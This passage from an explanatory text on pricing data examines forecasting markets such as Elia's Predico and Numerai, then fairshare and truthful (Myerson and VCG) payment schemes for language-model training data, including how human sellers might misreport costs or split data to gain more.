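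Exact Shapley shares are practical to compute for eight suppliers, because there are 256 possible combinations of suppliers and fitting a linear regression to each takes very little computing time.

Pinson and colleagues prove that suppliers do best by sending their true data, because adding noise raises the expected loss and so lowers the payment. The result holds only approximately when the sample of hours is limited.

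The proof doesn't cover the buyer. A buyer that states its true φ pays the full value of the improvement and gains nothing. If it states half of φ, it pays half as much for the same forecast. In the marketplace of Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, a low bidder gets degraded data, but this market has no such penalty. Pinson and colleagues assume that suppliers accept any payment. They suggest that suppliers could set a minimum payment, which would help, but the price would then depend on bargaining again.

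### Past fit and later forecasts

The buyer can measure the fall in loss on the past data used to fit the model, or on forecasts the model makes afterwards. Measuring it on past data overstates the value of suppliers' data. Adding another data series, even a random one, never raises a regression's loss on the data used to fit it, because the regression can assign that series a weight of zero. In practice the regression will fit some accidental pattern in the series, and the buyer will pay for it even though it doesn't help forecast the next hour's wind.

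The buyer cares about later forecasts because they determine its penalties. But the supplier must hand over past data before any forecasts can be made, and it may want to be paid for that data. Pinson and colleagues therefore combine a payment for the past data with a payment for the later forecasts.

A supplier's data can also make later forecasts worse, which gives the supplier a negative Shapley share. One proposed correction counts negative contributions as zero. Another uses their absolute size, which would pay a supplier for making forecasts worse. Pinson and colleagues leave open which is better, but the absolute version seems to encourage suppliers to send noise.

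The researchers tested the market on nine wind farms in South Carolina, all within 150 kilometres of each other. The power figures came from a detailed simulation of real sites and covered seven years. Each farm in turn acted as the buyer and forecast its output one hour ahead. The researchers fitted the models to the first 10,000 hours and forecast the next 10,000. They set φ at $0.50 per percentage point of loss per hour for fit to past data, and at $1.50 for later forecasts.

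With the other farms' data, farm 1's loss fell from 2.82% to 2.32% on past data and from 3.09% to 2.53% on later forecasts. The table shows what farm 1 paid four of its eight suppliers and the total it paid all eight.

| Supplier | For past fit | For later forecasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm 2 | $574 | $2,285 | $2,859 |
| Farm 3 | $802 | $1,887 | $2,689 |
| Farm 5 | $204 | $972 | $1,176 |
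| Farm 9 | $94 | $368 | $462 |
| All eight farms | $2,439 | $8,417 | $10,856 |

Farm 3 contributed about a third of the improvement on past data but only 22% of the improvement in later forecasts. Farm 1 would have paid farm 3 about $3,570 if it had divided the whole $10,856 according to past fit, and about $2,430 if it had divided the money according to later forecasts. Fixing the price in advance, even from 10,000 hours of data, would have overpaid farm 3 by nearly half.

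All nine farms forecast better with the others' data, and their loss on later forecasts fell by 8% to 22%. In a second test, the model and the payments were updated every hour for seven years, with recent hours counting most. In that test, payments for past fit and for later forecasts were divided among the farms in much the same way, because each hour's error was used first to test the forecast and then to update the model. The best-paid farm earned about $200,000 over the seven years, or $3.26 for each hourly reading.

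The dollar amounts depend entirely on φ, which the researchers chose. They used the same φ per percentage point for every farm, although capacities range from 1.2 to 38 megawatts. Farm 1 has a capacity of 1.75 megawatts, and its typical error on later forecasts fell from about 17.6% of capacity to 15.9%, a drop of about 0.03 megawatt-hours per hour. It paid about $29 per megawatt-hour of error avoided, while electricity in the example sold for about $40 per megawatt-hour. The largest farm would have paid about $1.30 per megawatt-hour of error avoided for the same improvement as a share of capacity. A realistic φ would rise with capacity, which would probably change which suppliers earned most.

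*Bayesian Regression Markets*, a 2023 follow-up, applied the idea to solar power in six countries, also with simulated output. It scores the probability a model gives to each possible outcome, so suppliers can earn money for making a forecast more certain as well as moving it closer to the truth.

### Copies and missing labels

Regression markets have the same copying problem as the 2019 marketplace. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) traces it to how the platform estimates performance without a given supplier's data. If the platform lets the remaining data substitute for the missing data, a noisy copy gets credit whenever the original is absent, because the two are correlated.

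The proposed fix is to keep the full model unchanged and replace the missing supplier's readings with random ones. Suppose the model predicts a farm's output as twice supplier A's reading, plus zero times a noisy copy of that reading. Randomizing the copy does not change the prediction, so its supplier earns nothing, and no similarity discount is necessary. The drawback is that an honest supplier whose measurements are just a noisier version of A's also earns nothing, even though the buyer would have paid for them if A had not taken part.

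Huang and Pinson (2025), in *How to Purchase Labels?*, consider a buyer that needs outcomes rather than extra measurements. For example, an estate agent may know the size and location of many houses but the sale prices of only some. The buyer purchases a missing sale price if φ times the expected fall in error is at least the seller's minimum price.

The buyer has to estimate the fall in forecast error without seeing a house's sale price. Huang and Pinson use two methods from active learning, which studies which examples a model should learn from next. In the first, the buyer calculates how much a house would reduce the uncertainty in its model, which for a linear regression doesn't require the sale price. In the second, the buyer trains several models on its existing data and looks for houses where their predictions differ. Both methods avoid Arrow's problem because the seller doesn't reveal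 the sale price until the buyer pays for it. On house prices and energy data, they did better than conventional methods with fewer purchased labels.

If a label is worth £30 to the buyer and the seller wants at least £10, any price in between suits both. Huang and Pinson test only the two ends of that range, with every label sold either at the seller's minimum or at its full value to the buyer. With better measurement, the two sides know how wide the range is, but they still have to bargain over the price within it.

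### A grid operator's version

Predico, built by the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC and used by the Belgian grid operator Elia, is the closest thing to a working market of this kind. It grew out of Smart4RES, the European project that also funded the work of Pinson and colleagues. According to INESC TEC's *The platform that seeks to revolutionise the forecasting of energy production*, the 2021 prototype used live data from some wind and solar farms to improve forecasts at others. Predico instead buys finished forecasts of Belgian offshore wind and solar power, without the forecasters' underlying data, and combines them into one.

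INESC TEC's *Participation Rulebook*, written for the proof of concept, splits the money in half. The five most accurate forecasters share one half, and the most accurate of them gets 40% of it. The other half depends on how much each forecast improves the combined one, measured by Shapley values or a similar method. INESC TEC calculates both after the actual output is known, and pays monthly.

INESC TEC's *Elia Program* sets out the current rules, which pay forecasters by rank and include no payment for contribution. Elia provides €7,000 a month for each resource, such as a group of wind farms. This is divided equally into four pots, for same-day point forecasts, next-day point forecasts, same-day probability ranges and next-day probability ranges. In each pot, €500 is spread over the month and paid to each day's top five forecasters, and the rest goes to the top eleven over the whole month.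 A forecaster who came first every day in all four pots would earn €2,160 a month, including bonuses for the smallest peak error. INESC TEC runs a second programme for the German grid operator 50Hertz, which also pays by rank.

When forecasters are paid by accuracy rank, the most useful one can be paid the least. Suppose two forecasters predict 104 megawatts, a third predicts 94, and the true output is 100. The third is the least accurate, but including its forecast moves the average from 104 to 100.7, which removes most of the error.

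Payment by contribution has a different weakness. It can reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they expect, which may explain why INESC TEC dropped it. Suppose the third forecaster expects 94 and guesses that the other two will each say 104. If its pay depends on the accuracy of the average, it does best by reporting 74, which brings the average to 94. Vitali and Pinson (2025), in *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions*, say that contribution payments are hard to combine with honest reporting when the payments must also add up to what the buyer spends. Their market therefore pays for individual accuracy, partly over the long run and partly on each day's forecast. The buyer agrees a fixed sum before anyone submits, so it can't reduce its bill by understating what the forecasts were worth.

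Predico deals with copying by checking identities. Each person or organisation gets one account, and the rulebook forbids submitting several forecasts of the same quantity under different names. Applicants must also show they can match Elia's own forecasts.

The platform seems to work. *Collaborative Forecasting Platform* (Carstens, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reports that in its first year, the platform's day-ahead forecasts had a typical error 6–8% lower than that of the forecasts Elia was already using, and its probability ranges scored 7–14% better. The researchers work at Elia and INESC TEC. They compared the whole platform with the existing forecasts, so the gain could come as much from combining several forecasts as from how Elia pays for them.

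### Numerai's tournament

Numerai, a San Francisco hedge fund founded in 2015, does pay for contribution, and on a larger scale. It gives contestants stock market data, and they train models on it and send back predictions. The fund combines the predictions into its Meta Model and trades on the result. Most contestants therefore sell modelling work rather than data, although a sister tournament, Signals, lets them use their own data.

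Contestants can stake NMR, a cryptocurrency that Numerai created, on their predictions. The Meta Model weights each set of predictions by its stake, so predictions without a stake get a score but don't affect the fund's trades. A contestant whose model does badly loses some or all of the stake. Numerai destroys the lost coins rather than keeping them, which removes an obvious reason for it to score contestants unfairly.

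Under the rules in Numerai's *Staking*, which took effect with the round that opened on 6 November 2026, the result for each round is:

gain or loss = stake × (8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC)

NCORR measures accuracy as the correlation between the predictions and how the stocks perform over the next 60 days, after Numerai has removed the part of the predictions that common factors explain. NMMC measures how much the same predictions add to the Meta Model. A contestant can gain at most 200% of the stake and lose at most 100%. The table applies the formula to a stake of 10 NMR, with invented scores.

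| NCORR | NMMC | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | Gains 3.2 NMR |
| 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.16 − 0.32 = −0.16 | Loses 1.6 NMR |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 + 1.60 = 2.40, capped at 2 | Gains 20 NMR |
| −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.40 − 0.96 = −1.36, capped at −1 | Loses 10 NMR |

The contestant in the second row was as accurate as the one in the first, but it lost money because its predictions made the Meta Model worse.

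Numerai also planned a penalty, starting with the 14 November round, for models whose predictions change a lot from one round to the next, presumably because following such predictions would require more trading. Numerai calls its measure of this change churn. A churn of 0.1 or less carries no penalty, while a churn of 0.2 would cut the 3.2 NMR gain in the first row to about 1.7. The penalty does not affect losses.

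The unequal caps could reward reckless models that have no skill. A model equally likely to score 1.5 or −1.5 would gain its owner 150% of the stake half the time and lose only 100% the other half, for an average profit of 25%. This matters only if scores are extreme, and the churn penalty may penalize some such models. Each round takes 60 days to score, so nobody will gain or lose anything under the new formula before early 2027.

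### Why Numerai pays for contribution

Numerai's founder, Richard Craib, asked how much the Meta Model's accuracy would change if one model's stake rose slightly. Numerai turned this question into a measure of contribution that removes from a contestant's predictions everything they share with the Meta Model, then checks whether the remainder moves with the stocks' actual performance. The calculation requires no retraining, and contestants can do it themselves, which they couldn't with the previous measure, True Contribution, which was also less stable.

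Numerai complained in *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* that many contestants with large stakes had chosen to be paid for accuracy alone. Their models were accurate enough to avoid losses but persistently made the Meta Model worse. These models kept their influence because stakes set the weights.

Numerai proposed paying only for contribution, and contestants objected. One argued that this would change the job from predicting stocks to retraining models every round to predict what the Meta Model had missed. Another pointed out in the discussion of Numerai's *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024* that if the Meta Model were perfect, every contestant's contribution would be zero, and nobody would get paid for building it. Leave-one-out value has the same problem. Someone replied that earlier payouts had already paid for the Meta Model. That seems fair to people who have been paid for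 years, but less fair to a newcomer who independently builds an equally good model.

Numerai compromised by paying for both accuracy and contribution. From January 2024, it weighted accuracy at 0.5 and contribution at 2. It changed these weights three times in 2026, to 0.75 and 2.25 in January, 3 and 15 in August, and 8 and 32 in November. In August it also moved to a 60-day horizon and changed how stakes work. The weights aren't directly comparable over time because the scores and stakes changed too.

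Numerai's payouts were worth $453,000 in August 2025, $478,000 in September and $254,137 in December. At those rates, the fund would pay contestants between about $3m and $6m a year, or roughly 0.6–1.1% of the $540m it managed in late 2025. It managed more than $900m a year later, according to Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* (2026). The payout formula doesn't depend on the fund's profits or size, so contestants have no claim on that growth. Numerai can also limit total payouts: *Announcing new payouts system mini-release* introduced a rule that scaled down both gains and losses once contestants had staked more than a set amount.

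There is less evidence on whether the tournament makes money for the fund. Crypto Briefing's *Numerai secures $500M from JPMorgan to scale its AI-driven hedge fund* gives a return of 25% for the year before the bank's commitment. A fund's return also depends on its own models, its trading and the market, so this figure can't show how much the contestants added.

### What carries over to a large language model

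Elia and Numerai both learn the outcome without much delay or dispute. A wind farm's output is known by the next day, and stock returns after 60 days. A language model's loss on held-out text is just as objective and even quicker to measure. But a wind farm's forecast error appears on a bill, while a language-model developer has no equivalent figure for φ. As the book experiments showed, the developer can also change which data looks valuable by choosing a different test.

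Recalculating a result without one contributor takes little compute in these markets because each contribution stays separate until the forecasts are combined. Numerai can change one model's weight in an average, and Vitali and Pinson calculate a day's payments in microseconds. Training a language model uses all the text to update the same parameters, so measuring one archive's contribution takes another training run or an approximation such as an influence function. Grounding is closer to the forecasting markets because a developer can have the model answer the same question with and without a given document.

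Suppliers in a regression market also have continuing leverage. Huang and Pinson distinguish buying extra columns of a table, such as a neighbour's wind readings, from buying extra rows, meaning more examples of the kind the buyer already has. The buyer of a column needs a new reading for every forecast, so a supplier who feels cheated can stop sending them. Training text is more like rows. Once the developer has trained on an archive, the publisher can withhold only future articles.

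All three schemes also have one buyer for each task. This simplifies measurement, because there is only one model to improve and one test to agree on. The same would be true of a developer buying data for its own model. Having one buyer also means that the buyer sets the total payment. Elia chose €7,000, and Numerai chose 8 and 32. Contributors can refuse to take part, but the calculation of their contributions only divides the money the buyer has offered.

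Paying after the outcome moves the risk of a bad forecast from the buyer to the seller, and a small publisher may not be able to wait for its money or absorb a low payment. The seller must also trust the measurement. Numerai's contestants can recalculate their own contribution scores, and Elia publishes its data. A publisher selling to OpenAI could check the fall in loss only if OpenAI gave it or a mutually trusted auditor access to the models trained with and without the publisher's archive.

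## Setting prices by marginal contribution, and why sellers may misreport

Elia and Numerai each decide how much money to pay out, and use the measurements only to divide it. A market could also let sellers name their own prices, once they know what their data adds to each developer's model. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) modelled such a market in *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* and argued that developers would benefit from paying those prices. By sellers they mainly mean annotators, who write and label training examples, often for very little money.

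### The fairshare price

Each developer in the model has a budget. For every dataset on offer, it estimates how much the data would improve its model, for example with an influence function, and converts the score to money:

value = γ × score + β

Here γ is what one point of score is worth to the developer, and β covers anything else that affects the value. Zhang and colleagues treat γ as known, much as the earlier examples used a value of $1m for each 0.01 of loss. The developer then buys the affordable combination of datasets with the highest value minus price.

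Sellers arrive one at a time. Each sees the developers' scores and budgets, works out who would buy at each price, and chooses the price that brings the most profit:

profit = price × number of buyers − cost of making the dataset

The most a developer will pay for a dataset is the value it adds or the money left in the budget, whichever is smaller. The seller's best price always equals one developer's maximum, because at any price between two maximums the seller could charge slightly more without losing a buyer.

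Suppose an archive adds $10m of value for developer X and $6m for developer Y, and both can afford to pay that much. The seller earns $10m by charging $10m, because only X buys, and $12m by charging $6m, because both buy. It therefore charges $6m, and X has a net gain of $4m. If the archive were worth only $4m to Y, the seller would charge $10m and sell only to X.

Zhang and colleagues call the seller's best price the fairshare price. With one developer, it is the lower of the dataset's value and the developer's budget, so a developer that can afford the full value pays all of it and gains nothing.

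### Why a developer might agree to pay it

A developer with bargaining power could offer less than the fairshare price. Zhang and colleagues assume that sellers who get less than this price become more likely to leave the market for good. In their simulations, the chance that a seller stays for the next round is the price it received divided by the fairshare price.

If a developer pays everyone the same low price, the sellers with the most useful examples leave soonest. Suppose it pays $4 per example to two annotators, one whose examples are worth $5 and one whose examples are worth $10. The first has an 80% chance of staying each round, and the second has a 40% chance. After three rounds, the first has a 51% chance of remaining and the second has a 6% chance. The developer ends up mostly with the less useful examples, as buyers do in Akerlof's used-car market.

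Zhang and colleagues prove that a developer that cares enough about the future does best by paying the fairshare price, as long as sellers react strongly enough to underpayment. In their illustration, a dataset is worth $2 to the developer in each round, its budget is $1 a round, and it counts a gain in the next round as worth 95% of the same gain now. The fairshare price is $1. Over an unlimited number of rounds, with the simulations' rule for when sellers leave, the developer's choices work out like this:

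| Price paid each round | Gain in a round when the seller is present | Chance the seller stays | Total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $1.00 | 100% | $20.00 |
| $0.50 | $1.50 | 50% | $2.86 |
| $0 | $2.00 | 0% | $2.00 |

A developer that looks only one or two rounds ahead does better by paying less than $1, but one that looks five rounds ahead should already pay in full.

This result depends heavily on the budget. Zhang and colleagues assume that a developer's budget is, on average, smaller than the value of the data, and the developer's entire gain is the difference. If the budget in the illustration rose from $1 to $2, the fairshare price would also rise to $2, the full value of the data, and a developer that paid it would gain nothing, however long the seller stayed. The developer would do better to take the data once without paying and lose the seller. In this example, it stops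 paying the full price once its budget reaches $1.90, or 95% of the data's value.

The largest developers are probably the most able to pay full value, so the threat of losing sellers gives them the least reason to pay the fairshare price. To keep such a customer, a seller would have to ask for less than the maximum. Any price from just above the seller's cost to about $1.90 could keep both sides in the market, and nothing in the model makes one of those prices fairer than another.

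### A simulated market

Zhang and colleagues simulated a market with two developers and ten sellers over 100 rounds. In each round, every seller still in the market offered a new dataset of 300 examples. One developer had a budget of 95–100% of the total value of all ten datasets, and the other had 90–95%. They compared four ways of paying sellers: the full fairshare price, half of it, a random fraction of it, and a fixed price equal to 10% of the average dataset's value.

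Developers gained more at first under the low fixed price, but then sellers left and the supply of data collapsed. Sellers earned the most over time under fairshare pricing. The developer with the larger budget also did best under fairshare pricing in the long run, while the one with the smaller budget gave up more in the early rounds.

For the developer with the larger budget, fairshare pricing took between 32 and 44 rounds to catch up with the cheaper methods, depending on how much the developer cared about the future. The budgets probably explain the delay. A developer that spends an average budget of 97.5% of the data's value keeps 2.5% of it each round, so it needs 40 rounds to gain as much as it would from one round of free data. Forty rounds would take less than a year if each were a weekly batch of annotation, but more than a century if each were a three-year licence like the one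 HarperCollins offered.

The collapse in supply also follows almost directly from the assumed rule for when sellers leave. At half the fairshare price, a seller has a 3% chance of remaining in the market after five rounds, and the model doesn't replace sellers who leave. Zhang and colleagues base the rule on research showing that people lose motivation when they think their pay is unfair. The rule seems plausible for a skilled mathematician with other offers, but an annotator who needs the income may stay, and a developer can often recruit someone else. A publisher whose archive already exists has even less reason to leave.

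### Scores tested on real models

The simulated purchases used real training data and real, though small, language models: Meta's Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, and two versions of an open model called Pythia, with 1 billion and 410 million. Zhang and colleagues ran separate markets for mathematics problems, medical exam questions and questions about everyday physical tasks. To test the scores, they treated each training example as a separate item for sale and compared ways of valuing it:

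| Method | How it values an example |
|---|---|
| Constant | Gives every example the same value |
| Random | Draws a value at random |
| BM25 | Counts words shared with 200 reference examples from the task |
| Simple influence | Checks whether training on the example would reduce the loss on the reference examples, without the curvature correction |
| DataInf | Does the same with an approximate correction |

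They marked 1% of each dataset as already on the market, worked out which of the remaining examples a developer would buy at each of five possible prices, and let the sellers choose the most profitable price. They then trained the models further on 2,000 or 4,000 of the purchased examples.

Models trained on examples chosen with BM25 or an influence method generally did better than the others. Simple influence gave the best combination of performance and cost. Zhang and colleagues did not test for statistical significance and said they meant the experiments only to show directions, so small differences between the methods may be noise.

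They also compared the simple influence scores with a more compute-intensive measure, which trains the model for one step on each example and records the change in loss. The rank correlation was 0.54 for mathematics and 0.42 for physical tasks. The final models were often similar whichever measure the developer used, especially when it bought more examples. Noisy scores are a bigger problem for a seller whose one dataset is priced from a single score than for a developer buying thousands of examples, because many of the errors cancel out across a large purchase.

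The method also scored each example separately, so two annotators who submitted nearly identical questions would both score well.

### Both sides have to see the scores

Sellers can calculate the fairshare price only if they know each developer's scores and budget, and how much a point of score is worth to that developer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a platform could provide these estimates. They leave markets where developers and sellers have different information to future work.

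A developer has a strong reason to hide this information. Suppose a dataset is worth $10m to the developer, but the developer reports $5m, perhaps by choosing reference examples that the data helps with only a little. The seller asks for $5m, gets it and stays in the market, believing that was the full price. The threat that sellers will leave therefore restrains the developer only if sellers can tell they were underpaid. In the earlier example of 20 publishers, the developer saved $40m because only it knew which archives were good, and it would lose that saving by sharing what it knew.

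Sellers who saw the 200 reference examples could also raise their scores by imitating them. The platform could keep the examples secret, but sellers would then have to trust it to calculate the scores honestly.

### Sellers whose data overlap

Zhang and colleagues prove their long-run result for one developer and one seller. With several sellers, overlap changes the prices considerably. In the first section's example, archive A is worth $10m alone, archive B is worth $8m alone, and the pair is worth $12m. Suppose a single developer has plenty of money and waits until both sellers have set their prices.

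If A arrives first and asks for its full $10m, B can ask for slightly less than $8m. The developer then buys only B, since buying A at $10m would leave it with no gain. If A foresees this, the most it can safely ask is $4m, and B can then ask for $2m, which are their leave-one-out values. Competition has cut the total to $6m, whereas one owner of both archives could have charged $12m for the pair.

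Sellers might not even settle on a set of prices. In *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets*, Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues study sellers who each post one price to developers with limited budgets. They prove that in some markets, at any set of prices, at least one seller could raise its income by about 36% or more by changing its own price. This happens because data is nonrival, since stable prices do exist for ordinary goods that only one buyer can have. A market of fairshare sellers could therefore reprice indefinitely.

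### Why sellers would lie about their costs

In the fairshare model, a seller's cost only determines whether it takes part. A developer would often like to know that cost too, to avoid using an expensive archive when a cheap one is almost as good. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) studies sellers whose costs are private. These costs can include producing the data and losing privacy by sharing it.

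A platform asks each seller for its cost and then chooses how much of each seller's data to use, so as to maximise

total benefit = the buyers' gains − the sellers' reported costs

Fan and colleagues start with the easier case, in which everyone knows what the data is worth to the buyers. Seller j's real cost is cⱼ × fⱼ, where fⱼ rises with the amount of its data the buyers use. The higher the cost the seller reports, the less of its data the platform uses. The seller's payment depends on the pricing rule.

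Suppose archives A and B each have a true cost of $3m. Using only A gives a total benefit of 10 − 3 = $7m, using only B gives $5m, and using both gives 12 − 6 = $6m, so the platform should use only A. If A falsely reports a cost of $6m, the platform will use only B. The table shows what A gets in each case if B reports honestly.

| Payment rule | A reports $3m, the truth: payment | Profit | A reports $6m: payment | Profit |
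|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $2m | −$1m | $0 | $0 |
| Shapley | $6m | $3m | $5m | $5m |
| Myerson or VCG (explained below) | $5m | $2m | $0 | $0 |

Under leave-one-out, A gets $2m because the model's gain would fall from $10m to $8m if the developer used B instead. This payment leaves out the $3m the developer saves by not needing B. A would lose money if it reported its cost honestly, so it overstates its cost to avoid selling.

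Under Shapley payments, A does best by reporting $6m and supplying nothing. A comes first in half of the possible orders of arrival, and in those the platform would have bought A's archive for a gain of $10m. A therefore gets half of that gain without delivering anything. Either lie reduces the total benefit from $7m to $5m.

A developer could fix this extreme case by refusing to pay for data it doesn't use. But a platform can usually use more or less of a seller's data, and the seller can then profit by overstating its cost a little. Fan and colleagues calculate how a seller's profit under leave-one-out payments changes as it raises its reported cost, ĉⱼ:

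change in profit = (ĉⱼ − cⱼ) × change in fⱼ + sum over the other sellers k of (ĉₖ × change in fₖ)

If the seller reports honestly, ĉⱼ equals cⱼ and the first term is zero, but the last term usually isn't. When other sellers' data can replace this seller's, a higher report makes the platform use more of theirs. The extra data improves the model, and the leave-one-out payment credits this seller with the improvement, although the other sellers bear the cost. The seller therefore earns more by reporting slightly more than its true cost than by reporting honestly. If the datasets complement each other, the last term can be negative, in which case the seller gains by understating its cost. With only one seller, the last term is zero and honest reporting is best.

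Fan and colleagues tested this in a small simulation. A buyer wanted to estimate an average, and three sellers each had a noisy estimate from their own samples. The platform chose how much weight to give each estimate, and a seller's cost rose with the square of its weight. A seller with a true cost factor of 5 did best by reporting 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments.

Misreporting seems to have done little damage in this example. Fan and colleagues report that the total cost (the buyer's error plus the sellers' costs) rose by about 2% under leave-one-out and 8% under Shapley. However, they calculated the 2% using a report of 6, not 9. The platform chooses weights based only on the reported costs, and its choice gets worse as a report moves further from the truth. If both figures come from the same market, a report of 9 must therefore raise the total cost by at least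 8%. That is still modest, but we can't infer from a simulation with one buyer and three sellers how large the loss would be in a market for news or medical records.

Sellers can also manipulate Shapley payments without lying about costs. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "shell company attack", in which a seller divides its data among several companies it controls. Unlike in the copying in the 2019 marketplace, the seller lists each document only once. Suppose two sellers have equal amounts of similar data, and the model's gain rises with the square root of the total. Each gets 50% of the money. If one of them splits its data between two companies, their combined share is about 54%, and it approaches 61% as the number of companies grows. The share rises because small pieces often arrive early in the Shapley orderings, when a little data still makes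 a big difference.

Lee and colleagues propose a version of the Shapley value for groups that they say is the only one to resist this attack. It values each document separately and adds up those values for each owner, so how an owner groups its documents no longer matters. But a seller could still gain by listing the same document twice.

### Payments that make honesty pay

Economists have known for decades of payment methods that lead sellers to report their costs honestly. Fan and colleagues apply two of these methods to the sale of data.

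The Myerson rule mirrors the one that the 2019 marketplace uses to charge buyers:

payment = ĉ × f(ĉ) + ∫ f(u) du, with the integral running from ĉ to infinity

The seller is paid its reported cost plus a bonus, which is the sum of the amounts of data it would still have sold at each higher cost it could have reported. Suppose a platform would use 1,000 million tokens from a seller that reports a cost of up to $2,000 per million, 400 million if the reported cost is between $2,000 and $5,000, and none above that. A seller that truthfully reports a cost of $1,000 per million is paid $1m to cover its cost and a bonus of $2.2m (1,000 × $1,000 + 400 × $3,000). If it reported $3,000 instead, it would be paid $2m for 400 million tokens that cost it $0.4m, and its profit would fall from $2.2m to $1.6m.

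In the two-archive example, the platform would use A at any reported cost up to $5m. The Myerson payment is $5m for any report below that, so A cannot raise it by lying.

Fan and colleagues prove that no truthful rule pays sellers less than the Myerson rule, as long as sellers never lose by taking part. If a seller reports a slightly higher cost and the platform uses slightly less of its data, the payment has to fall by exactly the cost that the seller saves. If it fell by less, the seller would exaggerate its cost, and if it fell by more, the seller would understate it. Truthful rules can therefore differ only by a fixed sum added to every payment, which the Myerson rule sets to zero.

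The proof assumes a fixed rule for how much data the platform uses at each reported cost. A developer that cared only about its own profit could save money by using less. In the example, it could refuse to pay more than $4m for A. It would save $1m if A's cost was below $4m, but miss a worthwhile purchase if the cost was $4.5m.

The other method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, named after three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. It pays each seller the difference its presence makes to everyone else:

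payment = the others' total benefit with the seller − their total benefit without it

With A, the developer gains $10m and B has no costs, so the others' benefit is $10m. Without A, the developer would gain $8m from B at a cost of $3m, for a benefit of $5m. VCG pays A the difference, $5m, which is the same as Myerson. Fan and colleagues prove that the two payments always match when the platform is free to choose any amount of each seller's data.

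VCG takes less computing than the Myerson payment, because the platform only has to find the best combination of data once more for each seller, with that seller left out. To calculate a seller's Myerson payment, the platform has to know how much of that seller's data it would use at every higher cost the seller might have reported. Fan and colleagues also tried the methods on a simulated language-model purchase, using the mixing law from Ye and colleagues with randomly chosen constants. They trained no models, but a developer could estimate the constants from proxy runs, with the errors described earlier.

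Under VCG, no seller gets more than its marginal contribution, measured by removing its data and leaving the rest of the purchase unchanged. In the example, A's $5m payment is well below the $10m the developer would lose if it dropped A's data and changed nothing else. When several developers buy the same data, the platform can divide each seller's payment among them according to how much the data helps each one. If the datasets overlap, no developer then pays more than its total gain.

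That guarantee fails when the datasets depend on each other. Suppose one hospital owns a set of scans and another owns the matching diagnoses. Together they are worth $10m to a developer, each is worthless alone, and each costs $1m to provide. Since the sale needs both hospitals, VCG pays each one the full $10m minus the other's $1m cost, or $9m. The developer would have to pay $18m for data worth $10m. Fan and colleagues leave open how to charge buyers in such cases.

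### When the developer's gain is also private

So far, everyone has known what the data is worth to the developer. In reality only the developer might know, and even it might not be sure. Fan and colleagues prove that when both sides have private information, no payment scheme can do all of these things:

- make honest reporting the best choice for both sides
- ensure that nobody loses by taking part
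- run without a subsidy from outside
- always produce the best total result

Suppose an archive is worth $10m to a developer and costs its owner $3m to supply. If the developer is to report the archive's value honestly, its report can affect whether the sale goes ahead but not the price it pays. The developer must therefore pay the lowest value it could report and still get the archive, which is the owner's $3m cost. By the same reasoning, the owner must receive the highest cost it could report and still make the sale, which is $10m. Someone else would have to provide the $7m difference.

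A platform can avoid the subsidy by posting a fixed price, say $5m, and letting each side accept or refuse, which gives both a reason to answer honestly. But an owner whose cost was $6m would refuse, even though the sale would have brought a total benefit of $4m. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar result for ordinary goods in 1983.

Fan and colleagues also prove that the resulting loss has no upper limit. In their extreme case, a seller's data would remove all of the buyer's error at no cost, so without the sale the error is infinitely many times larger than it could have been. Language models can't reach this extreme because they can't predict text perfectly. In the example from the first section, failing to buy both archives would leave the model's loss at 2.00 instead of 1.88, which is only 6% higher, but the developer would miss out on the full $12m.

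The problem also matters less when costs are clearly lower than values. If everyone knows that owners' costs are below $1m and that any developer would gain at least $2m, a posted price of $1.5m always leads to a sale, and nobody has a reason to lie. This may be true of many existing archives, which cost very little to copy. It is less likely to be true of news sites that would lose readers to an AI product, or of patients' records, because the owner's cost could be large and hard for others to judge.

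### The most a developer should pay, and the least a seller can accept

Marginal contribution limits what a developer should pay, but the limit depends on the price of the alternatives as well as the model's performance.

| What else the developer could buy | Most it should pay for A |
|---|---|
| Nothing similar | $10m |
| B, for $6m | $8m |
| B, for $3m | $5m |
| Free text as good as A | $0 |

In the third row, the developer could gain $5m by buying either A or B, so it should pay at most $5m for A. The leave-one-out value of $2m is too low a limit here because it treats B as free.

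Marginal contribution doesn't measure what the seller needs to be paid to take part. Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs (2025), in *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure*, point out that contributors whose marginal value is close to zero would get nothing, even though someone had to collect and assess their data. The thousand overlapping books in the earlier example are an extreme case. The buyer may also not discover that data is redundant until after the seller has paid to produce it, so a seller that expects payment by marginal contribution bears the risk that someone else has already supplied the same data.

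Kandpal and Raffel, in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, start instead from the cost of producing the data. They estimate the monetary value of the human labour behind it and argue that paying the people who did that work should be the largest expense in building a model. A price based on labour would give the author of a long, redundant book more than the author of a short, useful one, and a developer would have no commercial reason to pay that price. But a labour-based price would cover costs that a price based on uplift does not take into account.

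Whether that matters for the supply of data depends on who else pays for the work. If A is a newspaper whose articles cost $20m to write, it might still accept $5m for them, because it wrote them for its readers and has already earned money from them. An annotator who writes solutions to mathematics problems may have no other buyer. If a solution takes $80 worth of work but adds only $50 to the model's value, the annotator will stop writing them, which is the right outcome under any of these pricing rules. If it adds $100, the price can be anywhere from $80 to $100, depending on how easily each side can find someone else to deal with.

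## One price for the whole bundle or a menu of versions

The same archive improves each developer's model by a different amount, so a seller that knew every developer's uplift could try to charge each one accordingly. Usually the seller knows only roughly how uplift varies across the market. It can post one price for the whole bundle, or offer several versions at different prices and let buyers choose, as airlines do with economy and business class.

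A menu of versions seems better than a single price for tying price to uplift, since buyers that gain more can pay more. But each cheaper version competes with the expensive one, and data buyers have unusual ways of improving a cheaper version.

### Adding noise to a model

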